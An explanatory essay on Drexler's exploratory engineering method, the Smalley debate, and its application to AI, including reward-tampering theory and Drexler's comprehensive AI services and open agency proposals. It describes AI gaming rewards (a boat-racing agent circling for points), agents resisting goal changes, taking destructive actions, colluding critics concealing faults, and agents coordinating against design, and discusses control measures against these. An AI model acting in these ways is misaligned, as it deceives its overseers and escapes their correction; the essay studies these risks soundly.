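Exploratory engineering uses known physics to show what a technology could do before anyone can build it. Drexler set out the method in *Nanosystems* (1992), his technical book on molecular machines, and explained it to general readers in *Radical Abundance* (2013). Writers on AI risk later borrowed the name and the style of argument. The method works well for questions about hardware, such as how fast a computer could run, but much less well for predicting what a superintelligence would try to do.

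### How the method works

Exploratory engineers use existing knowledge to learn about products that nobody can deliver yet, Drexler wrote in a passage collected in Goodreads' *Radical Abundance Quotes*. Their work differs from science, which seeks new knowledge, and from ordinary engineering, which seeks to deliver new products. Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler* quotes him describing the subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law".

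Exploratory engineering starts with a goal, such as a machine that can position reactive molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, and the engineer may use only established physics to reach it. Phoenix, in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*, quotes the rule from an appendix to *Nanosystems*, where Drexler rejects any device that needs a material stronger than any already known or described by accepted physical models. A stronger material may well turn up one day, but the argument for a device can't depend on it.

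Next, the engineer chooses designs that are easy to analyse, even if they would make worse products. Drexler favoured stiff, diamond-like parts and symmetrical bearings, partly because their behaviour is much easier to calculate than a floppy protein's.

The engineer also adds safety margins, which can require surprisingly little change to the design. Heat makes any tiny arm tremble, with a typical error of √(kT/s), where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and s is the arm's stiffness. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre strays by about 0.02 nanometres. If a step fails when the arm strays by 0.1 nanometres either way along one axis, it will fail about once in a million tries. Doubling the stiffness reduces this to about once in 270 billion.

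Finally, the engineer claims only a lower bound on performance. If a cautious design works on paper, future engineers should be able to do at least that well, and probably better. In the appendix, Drexler limits his aim to describing "lower bounds to the performance achievable with physically possible classes of devices". He gives no date there, and in Oxford Martin School's *Don't count on nanotechnology to find the 'fix' for C02 emissions* he says the time needed to reach these technologies is "unknown". Oxford Martin School's *Physical Law and the Future of Nanotechnology*, a summary of his 2013 lecture, says that a method grounded in physics and engineering can answer "a limited yet illuminating range of questions".

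*Nanosystems* grew out of Drexler's MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), which he wrote under Marvin Minsky. According to Open Philanthropy's notes of a conversation with him (2015), Drexler meant the book to argue more conservatively and concretely than his earlier work. Even so, it concludes that a system could assemble a kilogram of product in under three hours, and that computers could carry out 10^16 instructions a second on one watt.

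### A rocket and a computer

Drexler's favourite precedent is the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky. According to a Fourmilab book review, Tsiolkovsky had shown by 1903 that a multistage rocket burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen could reach orbit, though he had no idea how to build the engines, tanks or guidance system.

The calculation rests on the rocket equation:

change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

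Reaching a low orbit takes a speed change of about 9.4 kilometres a second, including what the rocket loses to gravity and air resistance. If the exhaust leaves at 3.0 kilometres a second, the natural logarithm of the mass ratio has to be 9.4 ÷ 3.0, or 3.13, so the ratio is about 23. For every tonne that reaches orbit, the rocket must have a mass of about 23 tonnes at launch, about 96 per cent of it propellant. Improving the engine lowers this ratio only if it makes the exhaust faster.

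To show that a rocket is feasible, someone also has to show that known materials can meet this requirement. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes Drexler on how early-twentieth-century engineers did this. They could not yet make large aerospace vehicles, but they could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures fairly well.

Suppose that the tanks and engines take up 8 per cent of each stage's starting mass. A rocket with one stage can't reach orbit, because it would have to burn all but about 4 per cent of its mass, and the tanks and engines alone weigh more than that. With two stages, each has to supply only 4.7 kilometres a second, so each burn leaves about 21 per cent of the mass it started with. The rocket then drops the empty tanks and engines, which are 8 per cent, and keeps the other 13 per cent. After two stages, nearly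 2 per cent of the original mass is in orbit as payload. This demonstrates feasibility because it gives a design, uses known materials and leaves mass for a payload.

Physics also limits computers. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat. At 300 kelvin, about the temperature of a warm room, that is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. A computer that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses, can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

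This second result only sets an upper limit. It doesn't show that anyone can build a computer that comes close to that limit, or that such a computer would be intelligent. It also applies only to erasing bits. Drexler's list in *Nanosystems* includes logic gates that lose less than 10^-21 joules each time they switch, which is below Landauer's minimum, so they must switch without erasing a bit.

Showing what is feasible below the ceiling requires a design. Drexler's computer would carry out 2 × 10^17 instructions a second at 20 watts, two thousand times Moravec's estimate of the brain's operations per second. The comparison is rough because an instruction is not equivalent to a brain operation. It also depends on the soundness of Drexler's design, which nobody has built.

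### Smalley's fingers

Richard Smalley made two objections to the design in *Scientific American* in September 2001, which *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) summarises. The first was that a machine would have to control about ten atoms in a very small space to control a chemical reaction, and its "fat fingers" would not fit because they are made of atoms too. The second was that the fingers would be "sticky", because an atom would bond to the finger carrying it and not come off.

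Two years later the two men debated the question in four letters in the American Chemical Society's magazine, introduced by Baum (2003) in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler complained that he had never proposed fingers. Since 1981 he had proposed positioning whole reactive molecules, and enzymes and ribosomes (the parts of a cell that make proteins) carry out chemical reactions without fingers.

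Smalley focused on the enzymes, which he agreed could do precise chemistry. But he argued that they need water, and so cannot make anything that is unstable in it. Living things, he said, have never made a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. He wanted Drexler to describe any other chemistry he had in mind.

Drexler answered that his factory would contain no enzymes. Conveyors would bring the molecules together, and most unwanted reactions would never start because the molecules involved would never meet. The atoms inside a molecule are bonded to their neighbours, so nothing else has to hold them. If a step gave the wrong product, the designer would change the conditions or choose a different product.

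That last answer depends on the designer's freedom to choose, which is central to exploratory engineering. Smalley's best point was his reply that he had never seen a convincing argument that the list of workable reactions was anything but "a very, very short list". He thought a robot arm pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, and that getting the right one would require a tool about as complicated as an enzyme.

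Drexler was right about the fingers, because Smalley had refuted a machine that Drexler had not proposed. But being free to choose a design helps little if hardly any designs work, and Drexler's letter did not show that many do. Smalley then claimed too much himself when he wrote that Drexler, by failing to provide a working strategy, had implicitly agreed that the idea could not work. He also accused Drexler and his circle of having "scared our children". Yet he acknowledged that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his own work in nanotechnology, an influence as clearly documented as any in this history.

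Experiments have settled a small part of the dispute. According to Rintamaki, a Japanese group in 2003 lifted single silicon atoms off a surface and put them back, working at 78 kelvin (about −195 °C). They used an atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with a very fine tip. So the "fingers" that move atoms are not always too sticky to release them. But Rintamaki, an enthusiast who wants to do such experiments himself, found only a handful of relevant experiments since 1992. He judged that the mathematics of *Nanosystems* "seems to work enough to be interesting", though perhaps not at the speeds and strengths in the book.

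Richard Jones, the physicist who met Foresight's millionaires in 2005, doubts Drexler's designs. But in Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, he agrees that working machines can exist at the scale of single molecules, since living cells are full of them.

Chris Phoenix thought the critics had misunderstood their job. He argued that scientists could check an exploratory engineer's calculations for mistakes, and if they found none, they should say "I don't know" and let engineers try the ideas. This is a fair rule for a critic who wants to declare something impossible, but finding no mistakes gives much less support to the claim that the design would work. Phoenix also complained that scientists were telling their students not to read the work, and if few qualified people have looked for errors, their failure to find any doesn't mean much.

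### The 2006 judgement

In a 2003 law, the US Congress asked whether molecular self-assembly, in which parts come together by themselves, was a feasible way to manufacture things. The committee that studied the question added a broader one about systems that could build complex products with molecular precision. The National Research Council published the committee's answer as *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter in a review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative.

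The committee accepted that Drexler's technical arguments "make use of accepted scientific knowledge". It also saw no fundamental physical barrier to patterning a surface atom by atom, and cited Australian researchers who had placed single phosphorus atoms in a silicon crystal. But to make large objects cheaply, the proposed machines would have to be very fast, almost perfectly efficient and rarely make errors. If a product has a million joints, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being faulty, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is faulty. Drexler had argued that engineers could reach the necessary standards and had proposed ways to tolerate faults, but hardly anyone had tested the key steps.

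The committee therefore concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speeds, error rates and efficiencies that such systems would eventually reach. It placed the work in the tradition of Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper, which led to spaceflight, and of later studies of the still unbuilt "space elevator", a cable that vehicles would climb into orbit.

Drexler could reply that he offered only a lower bound, not a prediction, but that would not answer the committee's other objection. A computer model can show that a structure would be stable once it existed without showing how to make it. Rocket engineers could develop their methods from ordinary metalworking, whereas a nanofactory needs tools that don't exist, and people may need similar tools to make them.

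The committee wanted funding for experiments that would connect the abstract models to something researchers could demonstrate. The Foresight Institute welcomed this in *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* and called the report "quite good compared to previous reports out of DC".

Freitas and Merkle, who wrote *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, had defended purely theoretical work by arguing that people will probably take longer to build something if they can't think systematically about it before it can be built. *Theoretical Applied Science*, an essay from Nick Szabo's website, defends such work less enthusiastically. It treats the hope of assemblers in the near future as false optimism that distracts from the real value of Drexler's work.

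### How fast could a machine think?

The term had reached AI-risk circles by January 2010, when LessWrong's short wiki entry *Exploratory engineering* was last edited. The entry recommends the method for showing that seemingly absurd capabilities may be achievable. Its related topics include cryonics and the "intelligence explosion", in which an AI improves itself faster and faster.

Bostrom made the best-known argument of this kind in *Superintelligence*. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while the processors of the time ran at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. Nerve signals travel at no more than 120 metres a second, while signals in a computer can travel at nearly the speed of light. A computer could therefore be far larger than a brain before signals took too long to pass between its parts for them to work together.

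Bostrom then imagined an emulation of a human brain that ran ten thousand times faster than the original. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The arithmetic is right, since five hours at that speed amount to almost six years of thinking.

Part of this argument is as solid as Tsiolkovsky's. The brain proves that physics allows human intelligence in a machine that weighs about 1.5 kilograms and runs on 20 watts. Drexler had used living cells in the same way. Goertzel's cheetah argument suggests that something better than the brain is possible too.

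The exact speed is much less certain. A processor cycle and the firing of a neuron do very different amounts of work, so a computer whose cycles are ten million times faster doesn't think ten million times faster. Nobody knows how to copy a human brain into software, much as nobody knows how to build a nanofactory. A scientist who thinks ten thousand times faster also still has to wait just as long for cell cultures to grow.

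We also can't tell from the argument what goals the fast mind would have. An emulation would presumably start with those of the person it copied, but an AI built another way might have quite different ones.

### Drug addicts made of mathematics

Luke Muehlhauser, then the director of MIRI, tried to extend the method to AI behaviour with Bill Hibbard, who had criticised the institute's guidelines eleven years before. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced their article in *Communications of the ACM*. In *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) wrote that engineers mostly made AI safe through testing and mathematical proof, which apply only to particular systems that already exist. They wanted to predict the behaviour of whole classes of future systems from their mathematical structure, and admitted that this went "a bit beyond" what Drexler had meant.

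Muehlhauser and Hibbard started from AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every universe a computer program could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. If one program is ten bits longer than another, its universe starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. The agent updates the weights as it observes the world and picks the actions it expects to bring the most reward. No real computer could run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many universes. They therefore used finite versions instead.

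Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had shown in 2011 that several kinds of agent like this would seize control of their own reward signal. Suppose an agent gets one point for each task it completes, and succeeds nine times in ten. If it could give itself the point directly, it would get one every time, and an agent that cares only about points will prefer that. Muehlhauser and Hibbard compared this with 1950s experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their brains' reward centres and neglected to eat. Daniel Dewey, whom Bostrom's group in Oxford later hired, argued that an agent that depends on people for its rewards would try to replace them with something more reliable.

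In 2012 Hibbard showed that an agent could avoid the problem if it knew something about its environment in advance and judged success by its own model of the world rather than by a reward signal. Tampering with the signal would then gain it nothing, because its model would still show the task undone. Dewey proposed agents that would learn what people value, though their designers would have to tell them what counts as evidence.

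Orseau and Ring found that if the environment can alter an agent's memory, even the simplest agent that acts at random can sometimes beat the most intelligent deterministic one. A deterministic agent makes the same choice each time the environment wipes its memory, so it never tries the alternatives that a random agent sometimes will.

MIRI's own research departed further from Drexler's rules by also studying agents with unlimited computing power. Nate Soares, who succeeded Muehlhauser as director in 2015, defended this with the example of chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly if it had time to examine every possible game. The program was useless in practice, but it showed people understood what they were asking for, and the remaining work was to find shortcuts. Soares thought nobody could yet describe an AI with good goals, even given unlimited computing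 power.

This is a sensible way to find out where people are confused, but it lacks the constraint that made Drexler's method persuasive. He kept to known physical law and refused to assume even a stronger metal. An unlimited computer breaks known physical law, so a result about one can clarify a problem but doesn't put a lower bound on what anyone could build.

### Can the method predict an AI's goals?

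Drexler needed only one design that would work, whereas AI safety researchers usually need a claim that holds for whatever systems developers actually build. Developers don't choose those systems for being easy to analyse. They adjust billions of numbers until a network performs well, and nobody can look up the network's goals the way an engineer looks up the strength of a beam in a table.

Physics limits how much computing a trained system can do with a given amount of power, but no comparable theory limits what goals the system will have or how it will behave in situations unlike its training. Doubling the stiffness of a mechanical arm makes its errors far rarer, but nobody knows what an equivalent safety margin would be for an AI's goals.

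"Conservative" also changes its meaning. Drexler makes conservative estimates by assuming low performance, because he wants to show the least a machine could do. For someone trying to keep an AI under control, the conservative assumption is that it is extremely capable, as Yudkowsky assumed in *Creating Friendly AI*. Both approaches are sound, but a writer who switches between them can easily present a worst case as a prediction.

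Muehlhauser and Hibbard had an answer to some of this. They accepted that their models might never lead to useful designs, and that some experts thought AIXI a poor route to human-level AI. But they compared their work with Butler Lampson's 1973 paper on the "confinement problem", which is how to stop a program from leaking the information it handles. Lampson also used theoretical models, and computer security researchers went on to work on the problem he identified. On this view, the method succeeds if it identifies a danger worth studying.

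That defence is fairly good, and some practical evidence supports the reward results. In 2016 OpenAI described a program it had trained to play a boat-racing game. The program kept circling to hit the same targets for points and never finished the race. It had found a gap in the scoring, which is milder than seizing control of the score itself. But the researchers learned this by running the program, and they could not have predicted from the mathematics which gap it would find.

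The results also may not apply to trained systems. AIXI chooses its actions to get reward, whereas developers use reward to adjust a network during training, and the finished network may have learned to pursue something else. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made this point in a 2022 essay, "Reward Is Not the Optimization Target". If he is right, a theorem about agents that maximise reward describes a trained system only when training has produced such an agent, which people have to find out by experiment. In his later work at Oxford, Drexler doubted that advanced AI had to take the form of a single agent.

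Muehlhauser and Hibbard cited past successes of exploratory engineering, including spaceflight, Alan Turing's theory of computers and research on quantum computers, but no failures, so their examples can't show how often the method works. They also credited the method with leading to the National Nanotechnology Initiative, although that programme mostly funded work other than Drexler's.

Yudkowsky and Soares still use the hardware argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They point out that transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even fast neurons fire about a hundred times. They allow a thousand transistor operations for each firing, and still conclude that a machine could think ten thousand times faster than a person. This allowance resembles Drexler's safety margins, but nobody has shown that it is large enough.

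They have to argue differently about what such a machine would want. They describe modern AI systems as grown rather than crafted, and compare training with evolution, which shaped people to seek out energy-rich food but produced people who enjoy sweeteners that contain almost no energy. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that an AI will want exactly what its developers rewarded. But it doesn't show how much the AI's goals will differ from what they rewarded, and that difference, unlike the trembling of a molecular arm, can't yet be calculated.

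## What did Drexler argue about superintelligence at Oxford?

At Oxford, Drexler argued that superintelligence does not have to be a single agent with its own goals. He expected advanced AI to arrive as a growing collection of services, each doing a limited job such as translating a text or checking a design. Together they could do anything a general AI could, including making new services. He called this "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS) and set it out in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*.

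The idea resembles Drexler's later thinking about nanotechnology, as the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo pointed out in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). By 2004 Drexler had given up free-standing replicators in favour of a desktop factory that couldn't get out of control. In CAIS, too, the ability to make new systems stays in the development process and isn't part of the finished products. But Drexler based his case mainly on software engineering, so the resemblance doesn't prove that one idea led to the other.

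### From nanotechnology to AI

Drexler joined the Future of Humanity Institute in 2011, and in 2013 he was still publishing and lecturing on nanotechnology. By 2015 he was writing about AI safety. His work that year described how developers could limit an AI without understanding its inner workings, for example by controlling what information it receives, or by restoring it to a saved state after each job so that it keeps no memory of it. One figure in the 2019 report is adapted from this work. His published work therefore seems to have turned towards AI between 2013 and 2015, although he had expected machines to take over much of engineering design ever since *Engines*.

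Drexler wrote the report as a series of online documents between December 2016 and November 2018, mostly in response to discussions among AI safety researchers. He called these drafts "widely-read". Wei Dai, the cryptographer who had debated Yudkowsky on SL4, remembered them as semi-private and thought Drexler did not want their existence to be public. Dai wrote this in a comment on *Reframing Superintelligence* (Shah 2019), AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's summary of the report.

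Drexler wrote in the preface that he was motivated by a "growing gap" between theories that equated advanced AI with powerful agents and the AI that developers were producing. Four years later, in *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, he added that the agent picture had "skewed the balance of alignment research". He still took the importance of worries about agents for granted. These reasons explain why he wrote the report, but not why he took up AI in the first place.

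### How AI could improve without rewriting itself

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "intelligence explosion" in 1966, and later writers usually pictured it as a single AI rewriting itself. Drexler thought an explosion was possible but didn't think it required a self-rewriting AI.

Drexler starts by assuming that AI will eventually be able to automate any human task. Those tasks include the parts of AI research that machines can't yet do, so AI will eventually automate them too. AI research consists of many different jobs, such as inventing training methods, writing tests, designing chips, consulting customers and watching for faults in finished systems. None of these jobs requires the ability to do everything. By 2017 developers had programs that searched for better network designs and training rules, though people still had to decide what the programs should search through.

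Automating research tasks reduces the human work needed for later research. Suppose a project takes a team a thousand hours. If machines take over 90 per cent of the work, the team can finish ten such projects in the same time, and at 99 per cent it can finish a hundred. Some of those projects will produce better research tools, which increase the share of work that machines can do, so progress compounds without any program rewriting itself.

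Drexler saw no obvious limit to this process, but there would be one if a few research jobs couldn't be automated. If people still have to do 10 per cent of the work, a team can't go more than ten times faster, however fast its machines are. The argument is persuasive about how superintelligence could be reached, but it doesn't include an estimate of when.

Drexler did not expect a shortage of computing power to be an obstacle. A reader commenting on Shah's summary worked through one of Drexler's comparisons. A speech-recognition system from the Chinese company Baidu needed about 10^9 operations a second, so a machine capable of 10^15 could run a million copies of it. Drexler guessed that the same task uses about a thousandth of a human brain, so a brain could run about a thousand copies. By this estimate, the machine has a thousand times the brain's capacity. He made similar comparisons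 for other tasks and concluded that the ratio was probably ten or more. The operations are easy to count, but he acknowledged that the share of the brain each task uses is a matter of judgement.

### General ability without a general agent

Shah defines a service as something that "delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". If no service exists for a task, a service that makes other services may train a new system or combine several old ones. The whole collection is then generally intelligent, even though no single service can do every task. Drexler wrote that the "C" in CAIS (Comprehensive AI Services) is effectively the same as the "G" in AGI (artificial general intelligence).

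Drexler thought people had trouble seeing this because they confuse learning with competence. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly, and an expert intelligent for what she can already do. An expert who took a drug that stopped her forming long-term memories could still solve difficult problems. People usually have both abilities, but AI developers routinely separate them by training a system and then releasing a version that no longer learns.

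Self-driving cars were his main example. A fleet of 100,000 cars gathers more than eleven years of driving experience in an hour. The manufacturer can use that experience to train one improved version of the driving software, test it and send it to every car. The cars don't have to learn individually, and they run only the software that passed the tests.

Drexler reasoned about rewards in the same way, arguing three years before Alex Turner's essay that a trained system need not seek reward because it does its work without receiving any. Shah replied that this argument doesn't cover the systems people worry about most, which keep learning or planning while in use. A system with an external memory might do so even if its developers had stopped updating its network.

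A group of rational AI systems can have inconsistent preferences, contrary to another common assumption, that the group would act like one big rational AI. Suppose three services rank three plans, the first as A, B, C, the second as B, C, A and the third as C, A, B. By two votes to one, the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The assumption draws on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximising the expected value of some score, called utility. No score can produce the group's preferences, because A would have to score higher than itself.

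This shows that a system of services need not be a single agent. It offers less reassurance about what such a system would do, since a company full of people who disagree can still pursue profit for decades.

Drexler expected developers to build some agents as products for particular jobs. He doubted developers would gain much from a self-rewriting agent with open-ended goals, because AI services could do the same work and would be easier to build. He still thought somebody would probably build one unless others prevented it, because so many people dream of it.

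### Why a limited task should limit a system's goals

Bostrom had argued that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as surviving, getting smarter and acquiring resources, an idea called instrumental convergence. Drexler recalled Marvin Minsky making the point in conversation around 1990. Minsky's example was a machine whose goal was to play the best possible chess, which might try to turn everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. If Drexler remembered the date correctly, two people at the centre of Foresight's circle were discussing this danger about a decade before Yudkowsky and Bostrom published their stories of machines that convert the solar system into computers.

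Drexler agreed that open-ended goals have this effect. But he pointed out that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is also reassuring, because it allows for a superintelligent system whose only goal is to translate one sentence. More computers next year would not help the system translate the sentence now, so it would have no reason to seek them.

Drexler also thought that improving a system for one job would narrow it. Making a racing car faster doesn't make it better at carrying passengers. If developers penalise an AI system for the computing time and information it uses, training should remove abilities the job doesn't need. He wrote that the parts of such a system would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination".

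This works best for short, simple jobs. A translator that must answer within a second has little use for extra power, but a system with ten years to reduce a city's traffic could use a lot of it.

Donald Hobson, commenting on Shah's summary, objected that developers can't block every dangerous shortcut because they don't know all of them. Shah replied that in Drexler's picture a system gets good at something only through practice. Its first clumsy attempts to escape its task wouldn't help with the task, so training would discourage them. Hobson answered that people can often carry out a new plan successfully on the first try, and that an AI that couldn't wouldn't be very intelligent. Shah's reply seems to depend on the systems staying less flexible than people.

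### A city's transport system, designed in two ways

Drexler's own examples were engineering design and medical research, but the same structure fits a city that wants a new transport system.

Suppose the council first gives the whole job to a single agent, with a budget, legal powers and the goal of making the average journey as short as possible. The agent makes a twenty-year plan and begins to carry it out. It might demolish thousands of homes, or make long journeys so expensive that people give them up, since either could bring the average down. If a new council wanted to change the goal, the agent would have a reason to stop it, because journeys would then be longer than under the original goal. The council could forbid each of these actions only if it thought of them beforehand. Nate Soares had made the same point using the example of an AI told to cure cancer, which might kidnap people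 for its experiments.

With services, the council would divide up the work along the lines that Drexler drew for engineering design:

1. One service interviews councillors and residents and turns their wishes into a specification.
2. Several competing services propose designs.
3. A forecasting service predicts the cost and effects of each design.
4. Other services criticise the designs and the forecasts.
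5. A model of human approval, trained on what people have said and written, flags features that residents would probably hate.
6. The council chooses a plan.
7. Further services schedule the building work, run the traffic signals and report problems.

At the sixth step, the council might see something like this (the numbers are invented):

| Plan | Cost | Average journey | Homes demolished |
|---|---|---|---|
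| Trams | £2.0 billion | 24 minutes | 300 |
| Buses | £0.6 billion | 29 minutes | 0 |
| Motorway | £2.2 billion | 25 minutes | 400 |

The motorway is worse than the trams on every measure, so a service can rule it out without knowing how the council weighs money against homes. The choice between trams and buses depends on that weighting, and Drexler would leave it to people. They have time to make that choice, whereas traffic signals have to change faster than any committee could decide.

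The advisers might still manipulate the council. If developers reward a design service whenever the council picks its plan, they train the service to persuade. Drexler wanted developers to optimise advice for how well it would work if the council followed it, not for how likely the council was to follow it. He admitted that competition between suppliers might still favour services trained to persuade.

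The critics might also collude with the designers. Drexler thought this unlikely if there were many critics, if they differed in knowledge and role, and if a single honest one could expose the rest. For example, if each of five independent critics has a 20 per cent chance of concealing a fault, all five will conceal it about once in three thousand cases. Five copies of one model would not be independent and could all conceal the same faults, so the diversity of the critics matters more than their number.

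### Would agents outcompete services?

The blogger Scott Alexander found Drexler's picture of superintelligence so natural that it worried him that he hadn't thought of it when he read *Superintelligence* in 2014. But the few people he showed his review, *Book Review* (2019), to before publishing it still thought AI agents were more likely. Many of them referred him to an essay by the writer Gwern Branwen on why "tool" AIs, which only do what users ask, are likely to turn into agents.

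Alexander had a similar doubt. People decide where to look, what to read and whom to ask for advice, and an AI that chose its own information like this might outperform one that was given it. AI systems had managed without this so far, but he didn't know whether they always would. If agents turned out to be more effective, he expected pressure to build them, and he couldn't understand why Drexler disagreed.

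Shah based his objection on recent AI research in vision and language, where training one network on a whole task had worked better than dividing the task into stages designed by researchers. He therefore expected services to come first and a unified agent to beat them at most tasks later, once developers had enough data and computing power. Ngo added that people use the same mental abilities for most of what they do. If many services needed the same abilities, it would probably be more efficient to build those abilities into one system, especially one that could learn new jobs without retraining.

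Drexler replied to Shah by email that a single agent only looked simpler because its workings were hidden. He argued that an agent that can design bridges and translate poetry must contain something that does each job. In the report he had accepted that training one network on a whole task works well, but he doubted that this would extend to a collection of unrelated tasks. For example, a system that had learned about people only from driving would rarely have seen a child chase a ball, which is common in playgrounds. He thought it should use a separate model of how people behave.

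The reply refutes the claim that an agent is simpler, but not the claim that it's more efficient. For example, one large network could learn about children from playgrounds and use that knowledge when driving. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the report, concludes that Drexler neglected foundation models, the large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many jobs.

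### Could the services add up to an agent?

Wei Dai asked what would stop someone from connecting a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and giving the pair access to the internet. Drexler had argued that putting every ability into one agent makes it more complex, but Dai thought connecting these two services would add hardly any complexity. Shah thought Drexler would not count the pair as an agent, because nobody had trained the two together to pursue a single long-term goal. He also said people could read the plan before the second service carried it out. Dai had already described how someone in a hurry could remove that safeguard by having the planner write for a machine instead of a human reader.

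Ngo thought long and complicated tasks would push developers towards a unified planner even if nobody was reckless. While writing his essay, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and that impression changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how to divide that work between one service for understanding and another for writing. Planning a city poses the same difficulty on a larger scale, because a tram line changes where people live, which changes how many passengers the next line will have. Some system has to keep track of all this for years and direct the others. Ngo feared that a system with so much knowledge and such a long planning horizon might have goals of its own and use the other services to pursue them.

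He guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into services too, and that their real disagreement was whether the divided version could compete. Drexler could point to human engineering, in which no one person designs a whole spacecraft. But engineering firms also have chief engineers, who have open-ended goals like everyone else.

The people in the system might not stay there either. Ngo imagined a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's advice and only slows the company down. If the company removes her and joins its AI systems together, it may well give them a goal such as "maximise shareholder value". Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous, and considered it more relevant than other threats. In the report he had predicted that senior people would keep their authority, because strategic decisions seldom need superhuman speed and giving them up is risky. They will certainly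 want to keep it, but boards and shareholders can overrule a chief executive, and a council gives up its authority without noticing if it always accepts the first plan on the list.

### Would there be time to prepare?

Drexler hoped that superintelligent security services would already exist when the first dangerous agent appeared and would be able to contain it, so he did not rely on the world staying free of such agents. This requires responsible people to have the services before anyone has a dangerous agent.

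Dai doubted that there would be a delay between superintelligent services and superintelligent agents. Anyone who could hire such services could have them build an agent straight away, and might do so in order to act before the defences were ready. Drexler expected a delay mainly because an agent of the classic kind would need conceptual breakthroughs and services would not. Shah shared this intuition because existing methods trained systems to do well over a limited period, and it was unclear how to use them to make a system that pursues a goal indefinitely. But he agreed with Dai that the question was crucial and that Drexler's arguments weren't strong enough to convince everyone. Drexler had also written that advanced services would make agents easier to build, which tends to shorten the delay he was counting on.

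Ngo concluded that technical researchers should still concentrate on agents, though he was less sure of this than of his other objections. He thought services were much less likely to cause an existential catastrophe, so there was less risk to remove. As an illustration, cutting a 50 per cent risk by a tenth removes five percentage points, more than the four and a half removed by cutting a 5 per cent risk by nine-tenths. Research on services would still be the better choice if it was much easier, or if it helped to prevent or contain agents, as Drexler hoped.

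### What people might do with the services

Drexler conceded that people could misuse AI services whose own goals were safely limited. In one of his examples, someone gives an AI system internet access and tells it to get as much money as possible into certain accounts. The system could bet against a company's shares and then make them fall by planting false news or crashing a power grid. He also worried about services that please the people they harm. He cited XiaoIce, a chatbot whose developers had trained it to form supportive emotional relationships and to keep conversations going as long as possible.

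Alexander connected this with a concern of Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI. People can easily measure a website's clicks and profits, but not whether it does its users any good. If AI gets better at whatever people can measure, it will help those who want clicks more than those who want to be useful.

Dai thought Drexler had framed the problem too narrowly. In the preface, Drexler wrote that his work pointed to "questions of what humans might choose to do with their capabilities". Dai worried that AI could worsen human weaknesses by default, even if nobody chose to do harm. He counted only three short paragraphs on such problems in the report, although Drexler had told him the problems were "critically important".

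Shah was more hopeful, because people could also build services that warn them about disruptive inventions and their own blind spots. Dai asked how anyone would train such a service, when there are so few past examples and each new technology creates unprecedented situations. He suspected that the most important protective services would be among the last to arrive, and it would be hard to keep people from using simpler services in the meantime.

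## How have Drexler's claims fared as AI agents have spread?

When Drexler published his report on AI services in 2019, few people used AI agents. By 2026 agents were a leading commercial product. Developers mostly sell them for limited jobs, as he expected, but build them on a few general models rather than many specialised ones. His plan for making AI systems check one another hasn't had a fair test, though in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to work together.

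### Separating plans from actions

After the 2019 report, Drexler worked on how people could use very capable AI for large projects without handing a whole project to one agent. In notes from 2023, he called his answer "open agency". Someone states a goal as a prompt, with a budget and a deadline. Several AI models propose plans, other models compare and criticise them, and people choose one. Separate agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, while other systems monitor the results so that people can revise it.

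A single agent holds its goal and plans internally, so it may defend the goal and hide the plans. In Drexler's open agency, the goal is in the prompt, and people can change it by writing a new prompt. The planners must write out their plans because other systems have to read them to act, and the critics can reject poorly explained plans. His everyday example is travel planning, where an AI system suggests trips, a person picks one and the system books it. He thought the same pattern would work for building a factory or developing a drug. He was content to leave driving and board games to single agents, because those decisions come too fast to divide the work this way.

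Drexler added that one large model could fill every role, so the labour can be divided without dividing the competence. This partly answers Ngo's objection that it would be wasteful to build the same abilities into many services. But a critic that is a copy of the planner may share its blind spots or its aims.

### What would stop the systems from colluding?

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Drexler recalls that around 1990 Minsky urged him to publish the idea of getting trustworthy answers from several untrustworthy machines. The article reprints the chapter of the 2019 report in which he finally did so.

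Drexler treated collusion among AI systems as a conspiracy that designers can make harder. A conspiracy is easier when it needs few members and can survive a few defectors. It is also easier when the members have similar histories and aims, can talk freely, deal with one another repeatedly, and all know that these conditions hold. Designers can reverse each condition. They can use many systems with different training and opposed tasks, limit which systems can communicate with each other, and have each system answer one question at a time without a memory of earlier ones. Adding more systems helps only if they really differ.

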